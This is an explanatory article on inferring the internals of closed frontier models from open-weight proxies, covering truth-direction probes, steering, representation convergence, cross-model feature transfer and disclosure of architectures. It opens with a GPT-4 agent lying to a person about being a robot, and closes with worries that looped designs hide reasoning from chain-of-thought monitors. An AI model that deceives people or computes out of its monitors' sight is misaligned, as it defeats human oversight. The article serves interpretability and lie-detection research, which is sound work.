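# Using open-weight models to interpret closed frontier models whose architecture is undisclosed

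## Why researchers study open-weight models to learn about closed ones

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by the internal computation that produces it. To do this, they need the model's weights, the billions of numbers that result from training. Some developers publish the weights, as Meta did for its Llama models and Google for its Gemma models. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and record what happens inside it. Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on their developers' own servers. Outsiders can use them only through a product or an API, an interface that lets other software send text and get a reply.

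The models that safety researchers and auditors most want to understand are mostly closed, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most third-party evaluations typically have access only to a model's outputs. Outsiders therefore study an open-weight model (the proxy) and use the results to draw conclusions about a closed one (the target). *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "surrogate problem" for the question of when measurements on open models permit claims about a closed one.

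*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) opens with a lie told by an agent built on GPT-4, a closed model. The agent got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by posing as a human with impaired vision, after noting in its scratchpad that it should not reveal it was a robot. An observer might be able to detect such a lie using a truth direction, a direction in which a model's internal state shifts for statements it treats as true, and away from which it shifts for those it treats as false. The paper's experiments found truth directions in LLaMA-2, an open-weight family, by running short statements through the models. A researcher who uses this finding to claim that a closed model with an undisclosed architecture also has a truth direction is extrapolating from open-weight models.

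### From tokens to probabilities

Most current language models are transformers. A tokenizer cuts a sentence such as "The city of Paris is in France." into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, which runs through all the layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), the stream is 4,096 numbers wide and there are 32 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel through which the layers exchange information and which does no processing itself.

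Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel and move information between tokens. At the full stop after "France", a head compares the full stop's vector with the vectors of all the tokens so far, and the comparison fixes how much weight each token gets. The head then takes information from those tokens in proportion to the weights and adds it to the full stop's stream. The feed-forward part transforms the vector at each position separately and adds its result as well. Because every part adds to the stream, its final value is a running sum:

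h(final) = h(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + [a(2) + m(2)] + … + [a(L) + m(L)]

Here h(0) is the starting vector, and a and m are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts in each of the L layers.

To predict the next token, the model rescales the last position's final vector, giving a vector z, and takes the dot product of z with a learned vector u for every token in the vocabulary. The results are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one. Softmax divides every token's score by the same total, so the total cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another. Chlenski and colleagues build on this:

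log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) = z · [u(TRUE) − u(FALSE)]

The left side is the log-odds, which an outsider can calculate through some APIs. The right side is how far the model's final internal vector extends along one direction. In a model as wide as Llama-3.1-8B, that vector has 4,096 dimensions, and the other 4,095 remain hidden.

The researcher cannot copy the numbers that make up her truth direction into the target model and expect them to mean anything there, even if the two models' residual streams have the same width. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, leaves a model's behaviour unchanged, so two models could compute the same thing in unrelated coordinates. At most she can claim that the target has some direction that does the same job.

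### What each method reads and changes

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the values the network computes as it processes text. Poulis and colleagues record the residual stream at the full stop that ends each statement, subtract the average, and fit a vector w such that σ(w · h) is near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones (σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1). The vector w is the truth direction at that layer. Marks and Tegmark prefer a simpler method, which subtracts the mean activation over false statements from the mean over true ones. Both methods require labelled statements and access to the model's activations, but neither changes the model.

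Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) caution in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes find correlations. A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not whether the model uses it. Testing that requires intervening on the model, which Marks and Tegmark did with activation patching. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked for a verdict, TRUE or FALSE. They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", saved the activations, and copied them into the Chicago run one token position and one layer at a time, recording the log-odds of TRUE over FALSE each time. Three groups of activations mattered: one over the city's name, one over the end of the statement and its full stop, and one at the end of the prompt, where the model's answer could already be read from the activations.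 They took the middle group to represent whether the statement was true, and looked for the truth direction there.

Steering also intervenes on the model, by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. When Marks and Tegmark added a vector along their truth direction, the model treated false statements as true, and when they subtracted it, the model treated true statements as false. This is better evidence that the model uses the direction than any probe accuracy, but it requires being able to change the activations as well as read them.

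A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. The researcher then works out what each feature responds to. Training an SAE requires activations from a large amount of text. Circuit analysis uses the weights themselves to identify which heads and feed-forward layers, connected in what order, compute a behaviour. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) multiplies out the query and key matrices, which determine where each head attends, and follows the value and output matrices, which determine what it moves, through to the final logits.

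None of this works through an ordinary API. On open-weight models, it has given fairly solid but limited support for the truth direction. One worry was that the direction might track probable text instead of true text. But a detector of likely text would tend to fail on negated statements about cities, where truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text correlate at −0.63. Another worry is that the direction might track wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier only on the words of city statements and their negations, then tested it on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. It scored 0.50, which is chance, while the published probes had scored 0.96 and 0.99.

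Even in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose weights are open, a truth direction works only at some depths and for some kinds of statement. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on plain statements about cities separates true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 it classifies almost all of their negated versions backwards. A single direction works for both only in the middle layers. For arithmetic, a usable direction appears much later in the network and transfers less well.

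### What each level of access allows

| The researcher has | She can | For the truth-direction claim |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Show that the system can produce a behaviour | Ask the target whether statements are true |
| Text with log-probabilities | Compare graded confidence, and see how it moves when she edits the input | Measure the log-odds of "true" over "false" |
| Open weights | Read and change every activation in a fixed version of the model | Probe, patch and steer, in the proxy only |
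| Open weights, training data and checkpoints | Relate a mechanism to its training data and watch it form | Test why the direction arises |

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, sort scientific claims by how open a model must be to support them. A closed model is enough for an existence proof, since one good output shows that some system can do the task. They consider evaluating or comparing closed models possible "only in principle". They conclude that mechanistic interpretability is not possible on closed models and is "sometimes" possible on open-weight models, because some questions also require the training data or training code.

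Researchers cannot look inside a closed model directly, so they try to get round this by arguing from an open-weight proxy. They still have to test the closed model somehow, which raises other problems. One is versioning, because developers update closed models, sometimes without notice, and withdraw old ones. On a test of recognising prime numbers, results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Another is credit assignment. The system behind an API may include a hidden system prompt, filters, web search and an unknown rule for choosing among probable tokens as well as a language model, and outsiders cannot tell which part is responsible for an answer. If the system correctly labels a statement as false, it may have looked up the answer.

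Open-weight models also let researchers measure the log-probability of any token. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something. It is informative to know whether a model assigns a higher probability to "leaves" than to "water", even if it would have written neither, and text output alone can't show this. They know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, neither of which is still available, that gives the probability of any token the user specifies. Some APIs return probabilities only for the token the model generated and its top alternatives, which is enough to compare "true" with "false" if both are listed.

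Even log-probabilities are becoming scarce. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Google's Gemini API. But in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, the user J_Kvt reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash don't return them, though 2.5 Flash still does. Chlenski and colleagues left the Claude and GPT-5 families out of their comparison because neither exposes log-probabilities. That may not be entirely true of GPT-5. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports getting them from both versions with reasoning switched off. Forum posts are weak evidence, so a researcher should check the API on the day she plans to use it.

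Policy papers use a coarser scale. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, where grey-box access can include some activations and the right to fine-tune. A public API that returns a few log-probabilities is at the limited end of that range.

The developers of the most open models, such as Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, release the training data, code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) along with the weights. Researchers can use these to study when the truth direction appeared and which texts it depends on. But these models may resemble the closed model less than some other open-weight model does.

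### The inference in its bare form

Without its technical detail, the argument runs as follows:

1. The proxy has mechanism M.
2. The proxy and the target are alike in recipe or in behaviour.
3. Therefore the target has M.

This is an argument from analogy, so its conclusion can be false even if both premises are true. Its strength depends on the second premise, which can rest on a shared training recipe or on measured agreement between the models.

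A model's recipe is the architecture, data and training that produced it, as far as these are public. Models with similar recipes should develop similar internal representations, and *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes how training might produce one of them, the truth direction. If true statements in the training text tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, a model can predict the next statement better by tracking whether the last one was true. The paper's one-layer toy transformer first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false along a line, and the paper reports a matching pattern in pretrained models. If a closed model learned from text with the same clustering, as seems likely for any model trained on large amounts of human writing, its training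 would also have favoured tracking truth.

An incentive does not guarantee the outcome, though, as LLaMA-2 shows. Its 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions come from the same developer and model family, yet they represent truth differently. Marks and Tegmark found that the smaller model separates true from false along opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", while in the larger model the two directions line up. *How High Is 0.6?* collects published accuracies that show the same contrast. A probe trained on the "larger" statements classifies only 7% of the "smaller" ones correctly in the 13B model, so it gets most of them backwards, and 55% in the 70B model, which is little better than chance. If two models from one family differ this much, a loose resemblance between an open model and a closed one is not enough to show that findings carry over. Developers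 also disclose so little that the resemblance is itself partly a guess.

Researchers can also measure agreement between the two models by giving both the same statements and checking whether their answers, or their log-odds, rise and fall together. This doesn't require knowing how the models were built, but different computations can produce the same answers. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, whereas a person would carry digits. Its answers didn't reveal this method. Any two competent models will agree that Paris is in France, so agreement on such facts is little evidence that they work alike. Chlenski and colleagues found that models that give the same answer often rely on different parts of the input.

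In a January 2025 review, Sharkey and colleagues list as an open question whether findings transfer between models. They distinguish whether a method developed on one kind of model also works on another from whether a conclusion reached on one holds for another. Successfully training a probe on a new model shows only that the method transfers. The hope that conclusions also transfer rests on the universality hypothesis, the conjecture that different networks learn similar features and circuits. They note that researchers have had little opportunity to test this hypothesis because they have focused so heavily on transformers.

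Marks and Tegmark concluded from one model family that LLMs "at sufficient scale" represent truth linearly. Poulis and colleagues later studied both Llama and Gemma models, and *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that truth probes work best in the middle layers of every model it tested. This consistency makes the researcher's claim about her closed model more plausible than it was in 2023, but all of these probes needed activations, which no closed model's API provides.

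## Stating exactly what is supposed to carry over

"The closed model has a truth direction too" can mean at least five things. The researcher could mean that her method would work on the target, or that the target behaves like the proxy. She could also mean that the target holds the same information, computes it by the same algorithm, or does so with the same parts in the same places. The table applies these claims to her example, from weakest to strongest.

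| Claim | Meaning for the truth direction | What would refute it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | A probe fitted to the target's activations sorts true statements from false ones | The probe scores no better than chance on new statements of the same kind | Very likely, but says little |
| Behaviour | The target's answers distinguish true statements from false ones | Its answers and log-odds are no better than chance | Near certain for simple facts |
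| Information | A linear probe can read truth from the target's activations across topics and wordings | Probes fail on new topics or negations, or a classifier that sees only the words does as well | Plausible, untested |
| Algorithm | The target works out truth by the same steps and uses the result in its verdict | Moving the activations along the direction leaves the verdict unchanged, or the steps differ | Weak |
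| Components | Corresponding heads and layers, at corresponding depths, carry out those steps | Other parts do the work, or the direction appears at another relative depth | Almost no support |

The order is rough, because a stronger claim doesn't always imply every weaker one. An agent that lies may have the information that a statement is false but write it anyway. A lie detector would be useful in this case, where the information claim is true but the behaviour claim fails.

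The method claim gets a high grade because it is easy to satisfy. A probe can beat chance on statements about cities by picking up which cities and countries often occur together, and almost any language model's activations will reflect that. The behaviour claim is the only one the researcher can test directly through an API. She has indirect support for the information claim, since truth probes have worked on both Llama and Gemma models. The algorithm claim is doubtful even among open models, because the 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2 represent truth differently. The component claim is more doubtful still. Within Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a usable direction for arithmetic appears at a much later layer than the one for cities, and if the developer hasn't disclosed how many layers the target has, she can't say which depths in the two models would correspond.

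Which claim she needs depends on her purpose. To argue that someone with access could build a lie detector for the target, she needs the information claim to hold when the target is lying. To argue that the developer could make the target more honest by steering, she also needs one part of the algorithm claim, that the target relies on the direction when it answers. To advise on which layer to monitor, she needs the component claim.

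### When two circuits count as the same

The phrase "the same algorithm" also raises a sampling problem, which Trott (2025) discusses in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. Trott treats interpretability as a science that draws conclusions about a population of model instances from a sample. Each instance has its own architecture, initial parameters and training data. Researchers rarely say which population they mean, and they can't sample it at random. They study the models that companies and laboratories chose to release, which Trott notes are not a representative sample of possible models. The problem is worse for claims about a closed model, because a sample of open-weight models excludes closed models by definition.

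Even two models with the same architecture and data are hard to compare part by part. The numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the first head of layer 3 to do the same job in both. Neurophysiologists face a similar problem with neurons in different animals, and they compare them by function, connections and several other properties. Trott proposes five such axes of correspondence for language models:

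- **Functional:** parts of both models do the same thing, wherever they sit.
- **Positional:** they sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- **Developmental:** they emerge at the same point in training, for instance after 2 billion tokens.
- **Relational:** they interact with other parts in the same way.
- **Configurational:** they occupy a similar region or form a similar geometric shape in the space of weights or activations.

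He considers only the functional axis strictly necessary for claiming that two circuits implement the same function. Agreement on the other axes makes the claim more convincing. An outsider can't use the developmental axis for a closed model, because its checkpoints are private, like its weights.

Trott's best candidate for a mechanism that generalises is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps the model predict the same next token. Induction heads appear in models of various sizes, at similar points in training and similar relative depths, and they work together with heads that attend to the previous token. From this example he draws two criteria for mechanisms that other models are likely to share. First, the function should concern the tokens the model actually handles and clearly help it predict the next one, so that researchers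 haven't imposed the category. Second, the operation should extend to more abstract cases, which would let it explain behaviour on a larger scale.

The truth direction does rather badly on the first criterion, because truth is a human category that researchers decided to look for before they examined the model. Ravfogel and colleagues partly address this by explaining how tracking truth could help a model predict text during training. The direction does better on the second criterion, since it might help explain why a model asserts something false.

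Trott's own experiment tested a simpler mechanism, the "1-back" head, which attends to the token just before the current one. He used Pythia, a suite of open models, in four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each size there were nine versions that differed in their random seed, the number that sets a model's random starting point. He examined each version at 16 checkpoints, running ten English stories of about 1,000 words through it. His score for a head h is its average attention to the preceding token over a sentence of n tokens:

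R(h) = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

Here A(i, j) is the share of the head's attention at token i that goes to token j. A head that always put all its attention on the previous token would score 1.

In models of all four sizes, strong 1-back attention emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to every model, with training step as its only input, explained 95% of the variation in the highest score at each step. Trajectories correlated on average at 0.99 between seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between models of different sizes. In larger models, 1-back attention emerged slightly earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher.

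Trott could predict fairly well when a 1-back head would appear, but not where. In the 14M model, the strongest heads appeared in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and across model sizes there was only some sign of a peak in the middle layers.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because any two curves that start near zero, rise once and level off will correlate strongly, even if they have little else in common. Trott also measured only where the heads attended and did not test whether the models' predictions depended on them. Still, he chose conditions that favoured agreement: a very simple mechanism, one architecture family and identical training data. If the mechanism's location varies with the random seed even under these conditions, the researcher has no grounds for saying which layer of an undisclosed model holds its truth direction.

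### Whether capable models converge on one representation

Some researchers expect information to carry over widely because they think capable networks develop similar representations whatever their design. The best-known version of this idea is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learned from pictures and another from text. If that were right, not knowing the closed model's architecture would matter much less.

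Their main evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. A vision model turns each image into a vector, and a language model does the same for each caption. For each image–caption pair, one lists the ten nearest images according to the vision model and the ten nearest captions according to the language model, then counts how many pairs are on both lists. The average share is the mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. It rose with the capability of the language model but remained low. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives an overlap of 0.135 for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, which means they shared between one and two neighbours out of ten on average, compared with about 0.01 overlap by chance.

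Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) have since challenged the measurements in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showing that some similarity scores rise with model size even when two representations are unrelated. Wide models score higher because, with many dimensions and few samples, unrelated data look partly aligned. Deep models score higher because researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best match, so more layers give more chances of a high score by luck. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, recomputed the best match many times, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

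Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities among the samples, had correlated at 0.86 with the language model's capability. After the correction, that fell to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

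Koepke and colleagues doubt that even shared neighbours are strong evidence that models agree. With only 1,024 items, two models may have the same nearest neighbour because nothing closer is available. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It held steady only if they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection. They interpret this as agreement on broad categories but not on finer detail. They also found that the rise in overlap with language-model strength levelled off for recent models, which weakens the argument that a closed frontier model must be close to the common endpoint.

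*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) defended a broader kind of convergence. It connected all the samples in each model by a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that joins every point, and checked which links both models shared. This shared structure also tended to increase with model size, and it exceeded chance in all 204 pairs. Agreement dropped quickly when the links also had to match in length. Under a moderately strict requirement, only 5.5% of the score for shared links remained.

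In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that these results can be reconciled because the rival studies apply tests of different strength to much the same models. Stretching a model's distances unevenly while keeping their order leaves each point's neighbours unchanged but lowers the CKA score, so two models can pass a neighbour test and fail a CKA test. They traced the collapse that Koepke and colleagues reported at least partly to the use of a fixed number of neighbours, which compares models at a finer scale in a larger collection. They also found that about 88% of the tree links shared by two models joined a point to its nearest neighbour, so the supposedly global measure mostly repeated a local one. Finally, they showed that the correction for picking the best layer can erase a real trend. With fixed layers, CKA still rose with language-model size after correction.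 Whether models converge globally therefore remains open.

The debate about vision and language models gives the researcher indirect evidence. Two language models have more in common than a language model and an image model do, and Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between models of the same modality stayed stable as the collection grew. That makes it more likely that her proxy and target organise statements similarly, but it doesn't show that both represent truth. Two models could give every statement the same nearest neighbours because both group statements by topic, while only one represents whether a statement is true, along a direction where the variation is too small to affect the neighbours. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the related philosophical objection that similar internal structure isn't enough to show that two models represent the same thing. A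 more direct test would compare individual features.

### Shared features across seeds, families and architectures

Such a test should be possible by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each model and checking how many features in one dictionary have a counterpart in the other. But the features an SAE learns depend heavily on its random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the seed. In a dictionary of 131,000 features, only 30% were shared across seeds. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) used a stricter standard, under which two features matched only if each was the other's closest match and their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. By that standard, between 1.1% and 3.9% of features matched across seeds.

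Both studies compared a model with itself or, in some of the pruning study's comparisons, with a version that had some weights removed. The low figures therefore reflect how SAEs behave and aren't evidence about whether different models share features. They are still a baseline for comparing models, because a 30% feature match between two models may be no lower than the match between two SAE runs on one model. Feature crosscoders avoid the need to match separately trained dictionaries by learning a single dictionary for both models.

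The most ambitious comparisons cross architectures. Mamba, a state-space model, compresses everything it has read into a summary of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token. If a model this different had the same features as a transformer, the undisclosed details of a closed transformer would presumably matter less. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) reported that most SAE features were similar in the two architectures and that Mamba's induction circuits resembled those of transformers. It also reported a difference in timing, since Mamba writes information about a token into its summary one position later.

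In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) report 99.98% agreement between the SAE features of Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m. They ran 10 million tokens of Wikipedia text through both models and recorded which tokens activated each feature. For each of 12,288 Mamba features, they looked for the Pythia feature with the greatest overlap, defined as the number of tokens that activated both features divided by the number that activated at least one. They counted an overlap above 0.35 as strong alignment.

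That figure is much weaker than it sounds. The best match in the study overlapped by only 0.41, and the researchers chose the cut-off after seeing the range of scores. They left a chance baseline to future work, and without one the cut-off means little. Two unrelated features that were each active on a random half of the tokens would overlap by 0.33. The study also picked each Mamba feature's best match from 32,768 candidates.

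*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It reports a similarity of 0.78 between the activations of Mamba and transformer circuits, but a functional similarity of only 0.23, with just 5% of features transferring between the architectures. Estimates ranging from 5% to 99.98% can't all measure the same kind of sharing. Until researchers agree on a definition and a chance baseline, none of these percentages can be used as the odds that a truth direction carries over.

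### Why similar representations leave the algorithm open

Even if the researcher could show that her proxy and the target represent statements in the same way, she still wouldn't know that they use the same algorithm. Suppose two small networks, each with one hidden layer of two units, receive two numbers, x1 and x2, and return their sum.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer | (x1, x2) | (x1 + x2, x1 − x2) |
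| Output | Both units added together | The first unit |
| Input (3, 5) | (3, 5), then 8 | (8, −2), then 8 |
| Same input, second unit set to zero | 3 | 8 |

Network A does the addition after the hidden layer, while network B does it in the hidden layer. Yet the two hidden layers are equivalent under every similarity measure in the Platonic debate. The distance between any two inputs is √2 times as large in B as in A, so each input has the same nearest neighbours in both, and CKA is exactly 1 because it ignores uniform scaling. Linear probes can't distinguish the networks either. For example, a probe can recover x1 from the first unit in A and from half the sum of both units in B. Only an intervention, such as setting a unit to zero, shows that the two networks use their hidden units differently.

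Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, give the general rule for linear networks. If W1 is the matrix that produces the hidden layer and W2 the one that reads it out, then for any invertible matrix Q

W2 · W1 = (W2 · Q⁻¹) · (Q · W1)

The right side has a different hidden layer and the same output. Setting the rows of Q to (1, 1) and (1, −1) turns network A into network B. Researchers used this freedom to build a network that performed its task perfectly while its hidden layer traced the outline of an elephant. Similar representations can also serve different functions. If network B read its second unit instead of its first, it would subtract, even though its hidden layer would be exactly the same.

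In the toy case, A and B arguably run the same algorithm, since they differ only in their coordinates, but the difference would still matter to anyone who wanted to know which unit to monitor. Braun and colleagues also found that some pressures narrow the choice of representation. Networks that have to withstand noise in their weights need representations that reflect the task, while good generalisation alone doesn't force this. Trained networks may therefore be more alike, for practical reasons, than the algebra requires.

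Strong similarity can settle the information claim. According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), if two representations are equivalent for reconstructing the input, they are equivalent for every task derived from that input. Classifying a statement as true or false would be one such task if the statement alone determined the label. But this equivalence is a far stricter standard than overlapping neighbours, and nobody can check it on a closed model from outside.

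Networks can also learn different algorithms for the same task, not just the same algorithm in different coordinates. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studied small networks trained on modular (clock-face) addition. Some used the "Clock" algorithm, which places numbers on a circle and adds their angles, while others used the "Pizza" algorithm, which works from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. The algorithm that networks learned changed sharply as the experimenters varied network width and attention strength. Developers of closed models may not publish details such as width.

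Two years later, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argued that both kinds of network carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by combining partial information about it. Both papers can be right, because whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. The same applies to the truth direction. Most competent models would count as using the same algorithm if it is described only as working out whether a statement is true and then reporting it. But the two sizes of LLaMA-2 already differ in how they handle "larger than" and "smaller than", so they would not count as using the same algorithm if the description included that detail.

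Even with full access to a network, there may be more than one valid description of how it works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined a tiny network trained on XOR, the function that returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network contained 85 different circuits that each performed the task perfectly, and each circuit had on average more than 500 consistent interpretations as a combination of logic gates.

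Sun and Toneva (2026) are more optimistic about representations in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They test whether two models share an algorithm without first describing it. Their method produces variants of one model by changing parts that don't matter for the task, so the variants should still use the same algorithm. It then checks whether a variant's hidden states are closer to the original's than to the second model's. If it can't tell which are closer, the two models' "congruity" is near 1.

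They first tested the method on 600 transformers they had built themselves, so they knew which algorithm each one used. Each transformer decides whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sort the list and compare it with the correct sequence, while others count and look for duplicates. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting designs and 0.01 between sorting and counting designs. So similarity across many variants can reveal a difference in algorithm that a single comparison might miss.

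They then measured congruity between real language models on a task called indirect-object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits for this task. The congruity scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and only 0.13 between them. Within Pythia, the result held from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, so a researcher could study the small model to learn about the large one.

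That supports extrapolation within a family, at least for this task. It is also a reason for caution about extrapolating across families, because GPT-2 and Pythia are both fairly conventional transformers and the task is among the simplest language tasks. Sun and Toneva's method also requires the weights of both models, so the researcher could use it to compare two proxies, but not to compare a proxy with her target.

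## Finding out how the closed model is built

How far a finding carries over from the proxy to the target depends on what the two models share, and the researcher can judge that only if she knows something about how the target is built. For a closed model, that knowledge comes in pieces of very uneven quality, such as a line in the developer's documentation, a leak to a journalist or a guess from the price. These are easy to confuse, because a guess that several websites repeat soon looks like a fact. She can guard against this by keeping a record of the target with one line for each architectural fact and one of four marks on each line:

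- **Disclosed:** the developer has stated it publicly.
- **Reported:** someone else has stated it, such as a journalist with inside sources, a former employee or a competitor.
- **Measured:** outsiders have worked it out from the model's outputs, speed or price, and the entry gives the error.
- **Unknown:** she has no source of any of these kinds. Every line starts here.

Each line also needs the exact model version, the date and the source's wording. A September 2026 statement about GPT-6 Astra may not hold for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. Disclosed details are still unverified, since nobody outside the company can check them against the weights.

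### What developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by university researchers since 2023, gives the broadest view of what developers publish. It scores companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of their training data to the effects of their products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

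That drop overstates how much information companies withdrew. The team replaced some indicators in 2025 and made others stricter, so the two averages don't measure quite the same thing. Companies that write their own reports also tend to score higher, but only 30% of those the team contacted in 2025 agreed to submit one, down from 74%. The team had to gather the information itself for six of the 13 companies it scored, including Anthropic. Some information did disappear, though. AI21 Labs, one of the more open developers, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researcher should save a copy of any disclosure she relies on.

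Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) includes a group of indicators called model information. The group's basic indicator covers the kinds of input and output a model handles, its size, its components and its architecture. According to the project's website, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI all scored zero in this group.

A company can score zero here and still have published something about its architecture. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes the models as sparse mixture-of-experts transformers, in which a router sends each token to a few of many parallel feed-forward networks. Google still scored zero, presumably because the indicator requires several facts together and Google left out the size. Anthropic isn't on the list of zeros, so it earned at least one point in the group, but that point may not be for architecture.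 The researcher can use the index to see which developers are likely to have disclosed little, but she still has to read the documents.

The open-weight developers Alibaba and DeepSeek also scored low, with 26 and 32 points out of 100. Their low scores matter less for architecture than for training data, because anyone who downloads the weights can see how many layers a model has and how wide they are, but not what data it was trained on.

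Companies mostly publish what customers can do with their newest models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup based on the companies' own announcements and model pages, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as having a context window of one million tokens, text and image input, text output, and a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. It also describes Claude Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use, as the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. So if the researcher can show that Fable 5.2 has a truth direction, she has very probably shown it for Mythos 5.2 too.

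OpenAI set the precedent for disclosing less in 2023, when it described GPT-4 as a transformer in its technical report but declined to give the model's size, other architectural details, training data or training method. That decision became important again in September 2026.

### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

On Tuesday 1 September, two days before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model had an unusual design called recurrent depth. A model with this design, also known as a looped transformer, passes each token through some of the same layers more than once before it produces any text. *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* linked Astra's better performance to this technique, which would also make the model reveal less of its "thinking".

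The report alarmed safety researchers because a model that does more computation between tokens may need to write less in its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Researchers rely on that text to notice when a model plans something harmful. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X within hours. He complained of "confused reporting" and said that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, Astra included, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", but he didn't say whether any layers repeat.

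Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, pointed out later that month that the looping had "no official confirmation". He still thinks it highly likely because of the report itself, the good results of looped models in published research, and Pachocki's statement. He considers the statement weak support, since OpenAI could also have reached that depth by using up to twice as many ordinary layers. *SMELT*, a September 2026 study he cites, estimated that looping reduces the training compute needed to reach the same quality by 6.8% to 18%. Such results are as much a reason to expect looping at Anthropic and Google as at OpenAI, which leaves the report as the only evidence about Astra in particular.

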